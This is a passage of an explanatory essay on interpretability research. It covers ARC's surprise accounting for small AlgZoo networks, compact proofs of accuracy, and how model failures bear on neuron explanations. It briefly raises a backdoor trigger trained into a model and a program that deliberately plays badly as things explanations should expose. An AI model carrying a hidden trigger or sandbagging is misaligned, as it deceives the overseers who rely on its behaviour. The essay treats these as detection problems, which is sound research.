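An explanation could score well on this measure just by including the answer, and a single estimate could be close by luck. For the AlgZoo networks, ARC addresses this by adding enough random noise to the weights to change the accuracy, then averaging the squared error over many noisy versions. A method that always returns 95.3% would then do badly.

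The other measure, surprise accounting, counts in bits how much about the model remains a coincidence:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The surprise of the explanation covers everything the researcher had to check that could have turned out differently. A yes-or-no fact with even odds adds one bit. The surprise given the explanation is how unlikely the model's behaviour still seems once we accept the explanation. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) works through a logic circuit with eight yes-or-no inputs that always outputs TRUE.

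| Explanation | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Each AND in one half also matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each of the 256 possible inputs could have given FALSE, so each output takes one bit to specify. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three quarters of the time, which reduces the total to 256 × log₂(1/0.75), or 106.25 bits. The last explanation shows that the two halves of the circuit always give opposite answers, so their OR must be TRUE.

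ARC says researchers fully understand a model when the total surprise is as low as the number of bits of optimisation used to select the model. Picking one option out of 1,024, for example, takes 10 bits. If the total surprise is higher than the number of bits of optimisation, a better explanation may exist.

### Forty bits for ten parameters

The AlgZoo networks that ARC has studied longest find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. They read one number at a time. At each step, a neuron's new activation is a weighted sum of all the neurons' previous activations and the new number, except that a function called ReLU turns negative sums into zero. After the last number, another set of weights converts the activations into a score for each position, and the network's answer is the position with the highest score.

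The smallest example has two neurons, reads two numbers and has ten weights. ARC also built an ideal version by hand. If its neurons are P and Q, each new number x changes them as follows:

new P = ReLU(−P + Q + x)

new Q = ReLU(P − Q − x)

The first position scores P − Q and the second scores Q − P. Given 0.8 and then 0.5, P is 0.8 and Q is 0 after the first number. After the second, P is 0 and Q is 0.3, so the first position scores −0.3 and the second scores 0.3. The network picks the second position, which is correct because 0.5 is the second-largest of the two numbers.

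The trained network's weights have the same signs but slightly different sizes. For numbers x₀ and x₁, the second position's score minus the first's is

a₀x₀ − a₁x₁

where a₀ and a₁ are positive and depend on which of six regions the pair falls in. In four regions, the network is right as long as the correct coefficient is the larger one, and it is. The other two regions contain the line where x₀ equals x₁, and there the coefficients should be equal. They match to within about 1 part in 2¹¹, or 2,048.

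We can calculate the error rate from that small mismatch. If we plot each pair as a point, the network's dividing line is tilted about 1/4,096 of a radian away from the correct one. The tilt creates a thin wedge of wrong answers on each side of the origin, and together the two wedges cover about 1/2,048 of a radian out of a full circle of 2π. ARC draws the numbers from a normal distribution, which makes every direction equally likely, so the network should be wrong on about 1 pair in 13,000 (2π × 2,048). The measured rate is very close to this.

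Sampling would need far more computation. We would expect one mistake in 13,000 random pairs, so measuring the error rate to within 10%, which takes about 100 mistakes, would require about 1.3 million pairs.

The surprise adds up as follows:

- 14 bits for the signs of the ten weights, and for whether each of the four weights between neurons is larger or smaller than 1 in size
- 4 bits for which coefficient is larger in each of four regions
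- 22 bits for the two near-equalities, at 11 bits each

The total is 40 bits, and the remaining surprise is close to zero because the calculation is almost exact. ARC considers 40 bits a plausible match for the optimisation that produced the network, since training probably had to make those coefficients nearly equal. ARC is therefore fairly comfortable calling this a full understanding.

The number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the sequence, so checking them one by one soon stops working and would eventually take more bits than the weights contain. For a network with 32 parameters that reads three numbers and is 98.5% accurate, ARC saved work by using approximate symmetries between regions. Its estimate roughly matched the one from sampling, and ARC believes it "more-or-less" understands the network.

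### Two neurons that track a maximum

The 432-parameter network has 16 neurons, reads ten numbers and is 95.3% accurate. It has too many regions to check, so ARC looked for neurons with simple jobs. Neurons 2 and 4 receive almost nothing from the other 14. After a rescaling that doesn't affect the network's output, their weights are close to 0, 1 and −1, which gives these approximate rules:

new N2 = ReLU(N2 + N4)

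new N4 = ReLU(x − N2 − N4)

The sum T = N2 + N4 is never negative, so the new N2 equals T. The new N4 is ReLU(x − T), which is the same as max(x, T) − T. The two new values add up to max(x, T), which becomes the next T. Since T starts at zero, it is always the largest number so far, or zero if every number has been negative. Neuron 2 therefore holds the maximum before the latest number, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number raised it.

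The table shows the results of applying these rules to the sequence 0.5, −1.0, 1.2, 0.3. The last two columns repeat the calculation with both weights into neuron 2 set to 0.95 instead of 1. The value 0.95 is invented to show how an approximation can affect the results.

| Number read | N2 | N4 | N2 with 0.95 | N4 with 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| −1.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.475 | 0 |
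| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.451 | 0.725 |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.117 | 0 |

With exact weights, neuron 2 ends at 1.2, the largest of the first three numbers. With weights of 0.95, it holds about 1.12, 7% too low, and loses another 5% at every step that doesn't bring a new maximum. If the remaining six numbers are all below 0.8, it ends at 0.82 instead of 1.2. The error can also change which neurons fire. Suppose the next three numbers are small and the eighth is 1.0. By then neuron 2 has faded to 0.96, so neuron 4 fires as if 1.0 were a new maximum.

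Errors also pass to neurons that build on these two. Neuron 6 follows the rule

new N6 = ReLU(N2 − x)

which gives the largest number so far, leaving out the one before the latest, minus the latest number. After the four numbers above, the largest without 1.2 is 0.5, so neuron 6 should hold 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. With the 0.95 weights it holds 0.15. An error of about 0.05 in neuron 2 has become a 24% error in neuron 6, because the subtraction leaves a smaller number with the same error. Neuron 1 leaves out a different number and takes input from four other neurons (2, 4, 6 and 7), so it can pick up errors from all of them. ARC says it has not dealt with these errors, and that they matter more for the more complex neurons. The trained network might partly correct for them elsewhere, but only an analysis of the remaining neurons could establish that.

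### A more accurate network that explains less

Leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, in which case the second-largest number becomes the new maximum. ARC used this idea to build a 22-neuron network by hand. For each of ten numbers, the network computes the maximum of the other nine, with 99% accuracy.

The handcrafted network does the task better than the trained one, but it doesn't explain how the trained one works. ARC could not match most of the trained network's 16 neurons to neurons in the handcrafted version. Five have the simple connections described above, but most of the other 11 are densely connected. The trained network must do at least part of the task differently.

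The handcrafted network's accuracy is also a poor estimate of the trained network's, since its 99% is 3.7 percentage points too high. By the sampling formula, running the trained network on 33 random sequences would give an estimate about as close on average. The handcrafted network also doesn't show why the trained network fails on 4.7% of sequences. The secret function in Casper's challenge had the same weakness.

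### A close fit that fell short

After the release, a reader of the AlgZoo post fitted a more general rule to neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8. Let M be the largest number so far, S the second-largest, and δ the number of steps since M appeared. The input that each of these neurons receives from the other neurons, before the network adds the next number, is approximately

a(δ) × M + b(δ) × max(S, 0)

where each neuron has its own coefficients a and b for every value of δ. ARC's formulas are special cases of this rule. For neuron 7, a is always 1 and b is always 0. For neuron 6, the two values swap when the latest number is the largest, because leaving out that number makes S the maximum.

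The fit had an R² of 0.992 overall, but closer to 0.95 on some subsets of the data. The typical error was 0.09 standard deviations overall and 0.22 on those subsets. Its author still called the explanation far from complete by ARC's standards. They only partly understood how the weights produce the pattern, had not looked at ten of the other neurons, and did not know how the network does parts of the task, such as tracking the position of the second-largest number.

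That position is the network's answer, so the rule can't give an estimate of accuracy, however well it fits. The rule's errors could also matter, because when the second- and third-largest numbers are nearly equal, a tiny error can change the answer, and R² gives those sequences no extra weight.

Another reader, Martin Keane, studied how the network produces its answer. He found that the activations follow a spiral over time and that the output weights turn the angle along the spiral into a position. Jacob Hilton, ARC's vice president of research, asked whether Keane could use this to estimate accuracy mechanistically, which would require deducing correlations from the weights rather than just observing them. The rule for neuron 2 meets that requirement because it follows from two weights close to 1.

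Keane then worked out which neurons are active at each step, so the remaining steps could be combined into a single matrix. When the largest number came before the second-largest, three directions accounted for 94–98% of the variance in the scores. In the opposite order, one direction accounted for 87–93%. But this analysis covers only sequences in which all the other numbers are zero, and it doesn't give the accuracy on ordinary sequences.

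About six months after the release, Hilton called progress on these models "fairly marginal". Christiano (2026) wrote in a comment on *Returning to ARC* that explaining them would still be "a huge milestone".

One person who replied to Christiano reported computing the 432-parameter network's accuracy from its weights. The result, 0.953019, exactly matched a figure from sampling. The code is private, and the exact match is a reason to doubt the claim. Even a sample of a million sequences has a typical error of 0.0002, so two independent figures should differ in the fourth decimal place. The match suggests that both figures came from the same sample. If so, the method sorted the network's observed mistakes by cause, which may be informative, but it didn't deduce how many mistakes there should be.

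ARC has made more progress on networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) starts with the distribution of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes its averages, its correlations and some more complex statistics. For networks with four hidden layers and 256 neurons per layer, the best methods had between a tenth and a hundredth of sampling's squared error for the same amount of computation. They did especially well on rare events. Using as much computation as about 5,700 samples would take, one method estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%. Sampling would usually find no examples of events that rare.

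These methods have good guarantees only for random weights, because training creates structure that they don't take into account. ARC's 2026 contest for better estimates also uses random networks. Hilton explained that if the contest used trained networks, entrants could spend a lot of computation beforehand fitting a predictor of the answers, which would be hard for a mechanistic method to beat.

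### Proofs that assume the worst

A stricter approach replaces the estimate with a guarantee. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. These networks give about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the number one below it, and copy what they attend to. The team used this explanation to prove a minimum accuracy for each network. Where the explanation left something out, they had to assume the worst case for accuracy.

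| Proof | Average guaranteed accuracy | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million sequences | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Check combinations of up to three different numbers | 95.31% | 34 million |
| Use more of the explanation to avoid checking every combination | 70.2% | 2 million |
| The same, with a cruder way of combining errors | 34.9% | 2 million |

The first row shows the networks' true accuracy. The shorter proofs rely on more of the explanation, and their guarantees fall because the explanation isn't exact. Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend using such proofs to grade any explanation of a mechanism, since a more accurate explanation should give a higher guarantee and a simpler one should give a shorter proof. Gross and colleagues found some support for this. Among proofs of the same kind, the guarantee tended to be higher when the simplified description fitted the network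 better.

The small errors left by simplifying the model were the main obstacle. In the part of the network that compares numbers, one pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next. But when the team simplified the matrices behind that part separately and assumed the leftover errors combined in the worst possible way, the possible error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, so the guarantee was useless.

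Suppose ten rules each have an error of 0.1, either up or down, and the network's answer changes only if the errors lower a score by more than 0.9 in total, which requires all ten to be downward. A proof that uses no other information about the errors must count this input as a mistake. An estimate that treats the errors as independent, and equally likely to be up or down, gives the mistake a probability of 1 in 1,024.

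ARC prefers estimates because it thinks useful proofs about large networks are unrealistic. A proof would have to rule out every harmful interaction between parts, and proving that no pattern exists is often very hard. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, but a tenth is still the sensible estimate. ARC would likewise assume that a network has no unknown pattern, and revise its estimate if someone finds one. In the example with ten rules, the estimate would have to change if the errors tended to point the same way, as they do when a weight of 0.95 repeatedly shrinks neuron 2.

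In *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, Gabriel Wu (2024) used approximate rules to estimate the accuracy of the kind of model that Gross and colleagues studied. The analysis roughly follows their proof that accuracy is at least 95.31%, but approximates the errors instead of assuming the worst case. According to ARC, the estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the guarantees did.

However, an estimate can be wrong without anyone noticing. If someone had trained a hidden trigger into a model, a valid proof would have to allow for the resulting mistakes, but an estimate could miss them until somebody found the trigger. ARC hopes to reduce this risk by building the explanation alongside training, so that it includes whatever structure training adds. A commenter on Hilton's *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* (2024) argues more broadly that ARC relies too heavily on explanations built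 from assumptions about independence, and sees little evidence that this is the natural way to describe what networks do.

### Explanations that nobody can read

For anyone who wants to understand a network, the strongest objection to ARC's standard is that it doesn't require a person to understand anything. ARC accepts that an explanation might be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible. An algorithm would read it and produce the estimate. ARC describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic, but perhaps not interpretability.

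A reader illustrated the objection to Christiano with a chess program. A traditional explanation would describe how the program chooses its moves, while ARC's could be a huge mathematical object in which nobody could find even the rules of chess. Christiano agreed that ARC's explanation would not let anyone explain those rules to a human, but argued that people could use it to answer questions they care about. It should predict how often the program wins from a given position, using less computation than playing the games would take, and help find positions in which the program fails. If the program sometimes chose to play badly, the predicted chance of winning would drop in those games, even though the output would never contain the word "trying". Similarly, someone worried about an AI system could ask how likely an investigation would be to find something badly wrong.

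This reply depends on a method that doesn't exist yet, and Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. The reply also doesn't help someone who wants to discuss or edit a particular neuron. For that purpose, "neuron 2 holds the largest number before the latest one" is already a good explanation, because it is short, it follows from the weights, and we can measure its error at every step, even though nobody has managed to turn it into an estimate of the network's accuracy.

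## Weighing failure on one task against success on a similar one

Researchers usually find a neuron's rule on one task and then state it in more general terms. Someone who studied a neuron on prompts such as "12 + 25 =" might explain it as "fires when the answer is odd", which should also hold for "twelve plus twenty-five". If the model gets the second question wrong, the explanation may be too broad. But another part of the model could also have caused the error, and a correct explanation predicts some mistakes.

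### A mistake that supports the explanation

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, studied how the smallest version of GPT-2 completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". Any two digits above 32 make sense. On average, the model gave later years a total probability 81.7 percentage points higher than all other years. They traced this to a circuit, a small part of the network that accounts for most of its performance on a task. Its attention heads bring the start year to the end of the sentence, and the last four MLP blocks use it to raise the probability of later years. When only the circuit received the real start year, the gap was still 72.7 points.

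No single neuron compares the two years. In the block examined most closely, each important neuron makes some end years more likely and others less likely. Together, the top ten of that block's 3,072 neurons produce a rough version of "later than the start year".

The researchers then tried other prompts. In this table, 32 stands for any year they used.

| Prompt | Correct ending | GPT-2's ending | What produced it |
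|---|---|---|---|
| The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17 | above 32 | above 32 | the circuit |
| 1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 1732, 17 | above 32 | above 32 | the circuit, another MLP block and two more attention heads |
| The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17 | below 32 | above 32 | the circuit |
| The war lasted from the year 732 BC to the year 7 | below 32 | above 32 | the circuit |
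| 1732 is smaller than 17 | above 32 | 32 | other parts of the model |

The third and fourth rows count against the explanation "this circuit works out which years fit the sentence". They support the explanation "this circuit raises the probability of higher numbers, even when the sentence calls for lower ones", because it predicts those mistakes. The last row is weak evidence about what the circuit computes, since the model didn't use the circuit there, but it does limit claims about when the model uses it. These tests were mostly qualitative, so we don't know how often each mistake occurs.

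A model's failure counts against an explanation only if the explanation predicted success. For example, the rule for the OthelloGPT neuron L1N421 correctly predicts that the neuron will fire in seven games where its firing misrepresents the board.

### How far a failure should move the odds

Suppose a model reads numbers up to 1,000 as single tokens and larger numbers in pieces. A researcher who has tested only the smaller numbers explains a neuron as "fires when the first number is even". The narrower rule "fires when the first number is even and no larger than 1,000" fits the same data. The model then fails on sums with larger numbers.

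If this failure has a probability of 0.1 under the general rule and 0.6 under the narrow one, it multiplies the odds in favor of the narrow rule by 6. But the model may fail because it has trouble putting the pieces of a long number together, even if the neuron's rule is general. If this possibility raises the probability of failure under the general rule to 0.5, the odds are multiplied by only 1.2. The table shows how each result would change the estimate of someone who initially gave the narrow rule a 20% chance.

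| | Failure under the general rule | Failure under the narrow rule | Shift towards the narrow rule | New chance of the narrow rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trouble with the input | 0.1 | 0.6 | 6 to 1 | 60% |
| Trouble raises only the first figure | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 to 1 | 23% |
| Trouble raises both figures | 0.5 | 0.78 | 1.6 to 1 | 28% |

The second row makes sense if the 0.6 already allowed for problems with the input. The third row assumes that such problems block four prompts in nine, whichever rule is true. In both cases, the failure is weak evidence until someone finds out whether the input caused it.

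Success on the original task doesn't help to choose between the rules, because both predict it. Ten failures with the same cause provide little more evidence than one, whereas two independent failures would shift the odds by a factor of 36.

A model can fail because it applies a rule where the rule doesn't belong, as GPT-2 did. To test for this, researchers can check whether the neuron is active on the failed prompts and whether ablating it removes the wrong answer. There are three other common causes of failure, and each needs its own test.

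### A narrower rule

If the neuron follows a narrower rule, its activations on the failed prompts will differ from what the general rule predicts, even when the information the neuron needs is available. Researchers can check this by recording those activations.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found that Llama-3-8B does arithmetic by combining many narrow rules. One neuron fires on subtraction questions with answers between 150 and 180 and raises the probability of those answers. The researchers matched 91% of the most important neurons for each operation to at least one type of rule. About 45% of each operation's important neurons were important only for that operation. A rule found on addition may therefore be no evidence of how the model subtracts, even if it concerns something as general as even numbers.

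To find out why the model makes mistakes, the researchers compared 50 prompts it had answered correctly with 50 it had answered wrongly. On average, more neurons had rules covering the failed prompts, not fewer as the researchers had first suspected. But the neurons' combined push towards the correct answer was slightly weaker on those prompts. This push depends both on how strongly each neuron fires and on which answers it promotes, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the neurons had failed to fire on prompts their rules covered. To find out, we would need to compare only their activations on the two sets of prompts.

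Sometimes the evidence for a narrower rule comes only from a model's behaviour. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits until its predictions of the planets' positions had an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, which by Newton's law is proportional to

m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, and r is the distance between them. Finally, they searched for the formula that best described the model's force predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. Three of the five depended only on a single mass. A model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law every time, so the task was learnable from that information.

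Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer relies on separate shortcuts for different tasks. But they did not examine its neurons, and a model can contain information that it doesn't use when it learns a new task, as their Othello results suggest. They trained models on small new tasks that depended on the board, then checked how consistently the models treated different games that led to the same position. A transformer already trained to predict Othello moves scored 0.70 out of 1, and one without that training scored 0.71. Yet Nanda and colleagues could read the board from OthelloGPT's activations with 99.6% accuracy.

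One possible reason is that the models rely on something narrower than the full board. When Vafa and colleagues trained models to reconstruct the board, the models often got discs wrong but still produced a position with the correct set of legal moves. If a neuron detects one pattern that makes a move legal, the model could still be bad at judging which player has more discs, so that failure doesn't count against this explanation of the neuron.

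### A correct result that later layers lose

A neuron can work correctly even when the model gives the wrong answer. Researchers test for this by checking whether the correct result is present inside the model when the model's answer is wrong.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) examines how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "What is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February, rather than moving six steps around the circle in which it represents the months. The same 28 neurons in one layer do the addition for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums.

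For questions about up to 12 months ahead, the model was right 82% of the time, and most mistakes involved passing December. To find where the errors arose, the researchers copied the part of the model's internal state that carries the result from a months question into an ordinary addition prompt. If that state contained a sum, the model should output it. For questions the model had answered wrongly, such as twenty months after October, it output the correct sum (here, 10 + 20 = 30) in 63% of attempts. Sums of 9 and 21 produced different outputs, though both correspond to September, so the copied state contained more than the name of a month.

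Some or all of the other 37% may be failures of the copying rather than mistakes in the addition. Across all the months questions, the copying produced the expected sum only a little more than 60% of the time, even counting outputs that were exactly 100 too high. The sum therefore seems to be present about as often when the model fails as when it succeeds.

These failures don't count against the explanation "these neurons add two numbers". But the model also cannot do explicit modular arithmetic, such as finding the remainder when 14 is divided by 12, and this counts against the idea that the neurons add around a cycle of 12. The failure would be surprising if the model used that operation for months, but not if it adds normally and has learned which month goes with each sum.

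A model can also compute a result without using it to check other text. *The Validation Gap* (2025) reports that several small language models can do arithmetic but fail to detect arithmetic errors. Some of their attention heads respond to whether the digits of a result match those of the final answer. Patching a few of these heads made the models significantly better at detecting errors.

### An input that never reaches the neuron

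The information a neuron needs may also get lost before reaching it. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 language models the same problems in numerals and in words. Median accuracy was 87.4% for numerals, 36.4% for English words, 17.9% for Spanish and 6.8% for Italian.

For each model, the researchers identified the 1% of MLP units that contributed most to its answers in numerals. They then measured how much its answer to each problem in words depended on those units. Answers that depended on them very little were almost always wrong, while those that depended on them more were more likely to be right but still often wrong. Many of the failures therefore reveal little about the rules those units follow, because the units had little effect on the answers. The study also doesn't show what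 the units compute.

A researcher studying a single neuron could test the neuron's input more directly by copying its activation on "44 + 22 =" into the model's run on "forty-four plus twenty-two equals". If this corrects the answer, the neuron probably didn't receive the right information from the words. If it doesn't, the result is harder to interpret, because other neurons' activations may need to be replaced too.

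ARC's 432-parameter AlgZoo network finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. When Keane set all but the two largest numbers to zero, its accuracy rose to 100%, so its usual mistakes must depend on the values of the other eight.

This doesn't show how those numbers cause the mistakes. They may disturb the neurons that track the two largest numbers. But setting them to zero also removes near ties between the second- and third-largest numbers, which makes the choice easier. Setting only the seven smallest numbers to zero would help distinguish these explanations. If the mistakes returned, near ties would be the likelier cause.

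### Testing explanations across tasks

An explanation can also fail on a new task that the model itself handles well. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) tested for this in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* by running the full model alongside the circuit they had found. They studied how four models predict whether a sentence will continue with a person or a thing. For example, "The bridge was inspected by the" calls for a person, while "The bridge was flooded by the" calls for a thing.

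The circuits often kept working when the researchers changed either the sentences or the type of word that should follow. When both changed, the full models still made the right choice 84–94% of the time, but the circuits did so only 5–52% of the time. The circuits didn't include everything the models needed for the new sentences. Without the full models' scores, a reader might have blamed the models for the circuits' failures.

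In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) found that such failures are common even within a single task. They created 32 variants of four tasks by changing the wording, difficulty or subject matter, then checked whether a circuit found on one variant could account for the model's behaviour on another. Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of the 136 pairs, in only one direction for 86, and in neither for 7.

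One task gives the model a list such as "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C" and asks what one of the boxes contains. A circuit found on questions about the first item reproduced 93% of the model's preference for the correct answer on those questions, but only 27% on questions about the eighth item.

Pooling examples from different tasks can hide this problem. A circuit found on arithmetic alone scored 0.92 on arithmetic and −0.17 on the box questions. A score of 1 matches the full model, and 0 is no better than having no circuit. A circuit found on an equal mixture scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on the box questions. Most of its connections came from the circuits for the separate tasks, so its high scores were not evidence of one general mechanism. A researcher who pools several kinds of prompts could similarly give one broad explanation to a group of neurons that follow several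 narrow rules.

Whether shared components are evidence of a shared rule depends on the size of the components. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* reports that circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP blocks overlap even between unrelated tasks, whereas circuits made of individual neurons are specific to their tasks.

Different neurons can also support the same operation. In *Artificial Unintelligence?*, Desai and Pendharkar (2026) found separate circuits in a Qwen model for seven tasks that involve moving around a cycle, such as weekdays, months and musical notes. The circuits shared few neurons. While the model worked on one task, the researchers switched off neurons from another task's circuit, then filled them with activations recorded on that other task. Activations from a prompt with the same shift, such as two steps forward, restored more of the lost performance than activations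 from a prompt with a different shift, by 0.65 on a scale where 1 is full recovery.

A rule can therefore apply to a second task even if different neurons matter there. The experiment used only questions the model had answered correctly, and Desai and Pendharkar leave open whether mismatched operations cause the model's ordinary mistakes.

### Leaving out the questions a model gets wrong

Many researchers study only prompts that the model answers correctly. For their swapping test, Huang and colleagues are stricter and ask for a task the model solves perfectly, so that the test assesses the explanation and not the model's ability. If a model can't name the year after 2000, a failed swap doesn't show whether a neuron carries the year. Huang and colleagues therefore count a task against an explanation only when the model solves it but the swap doesn't have the expected effect.

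Selecting correct answers also helps researchers find the relevant neurons. de Varda and colleagues identified important units from numeral problems that Llama-3.1-8B had answered wrongly. How much the model relied on those units didn't predict which English problems it would get right (the correlation was −0.05). The correlation was 0.38 for units identified from correct answers, though the researchers had four times as many correct answers as wrong ones.

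However, this selection can make a narrow rule look general. Suppose an explanation predicts that a neuron will fire on 100 prompts, but the neuron fires on only 60. The model answers 57 of those 60 correctly, but only 8 of the other 40.

| Prompts tested | Neuron fires | Precision of the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 60 | 60% |
| The 65 answered correctly | 57 | 88% |
| The 35 answered wrongly | 3 | 9% |

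Someone who kept only the correct answers would report a precision of 88% and miss that the neuron almost never activates when the model fails. They would also discard the prompts on which GPT-2 gave a later year instead of an earlier one, which are some of the best evidence about what its circuit does.

Punzo and colleagues excluded between 50% and 55% of their sentence pairs, depending on the model, because the model failed on them. They acknowledge that their results don't explain those failures.

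A researcher can avoid most of this problem by finding the rule on correct answers, then testing it on both correct and wrong ones and scoring the two groups separately. Nikankin and colleagues did something similar when they identified neurons from correctly answered prompts and then examined how those neurons behaved on the model's mistakes. Methods that need a successful answer, such as the swapping test, still reveal little about the failures. De Varda and colleagues avoided this limitation by measuring what contributed to the answer the model gave, right or wrong.

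### Competence and performance

Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, the underlying ability to do something, from performance, what someone does on a particular occasion. A person who can multiply may still make a mistake when tired. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies this distinction to machines, asking when their strange failures reflect a deep difference from people and when only a superficial one. In the months example, the ability to add is a competence, and the 82% accuracy measures performance.

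One objection is that this distinction can excuse any failure, which would leave the explanation making no predictions. A defender of the model can blame the input if it fails on number words, and blame the later layers if it still fails with numerals.

Blaming a model's failure on an obstacle is itself a claim about the model, so it needs its own test. Researchers can often test it by removing the supposed obstacle and repeating the task. They should say in advance what the obstacle is and what should happen without it. They also need a control, since the intervention might supply the missing ability. For example, if a researcher copies in activations that already contain the answer, the model may succeed without computing it. Desai and Pendharkar's comparison is a good example of a control, because both sets of activations came from the same task but only one set came from the right operation.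 If both had repaired the answer equally well, the repair would not have been evidence about the operation.

Researchers can also judge a model too harshly. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* describes anthropofabulation, the bias of scoring a nonhuman system against an inflated idea of what humans can do. De Varda and colleagues start by observing that anyone who can solve "2 + 5" can also solve "two plus five". But their test problems had two or three numbers of two or three digits each, and the models had to answer immediately. Many people would make mistakes solving these in their heads, so a fair comparison would need human scores on the same problems.

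How much a failure should count depends on the result of such tests. In the example with even numbers, suppose the researcher finds a way to give the neuron the long numbers in a form it can use. If the neuron now fires on the even ones and the model answers correctly, the original failure was no reason to prefer the narrow rule. If the neuron still doesn't fire, the form of the input no longer explains the failure, which should then count at close to its full weight of 6 to 1.
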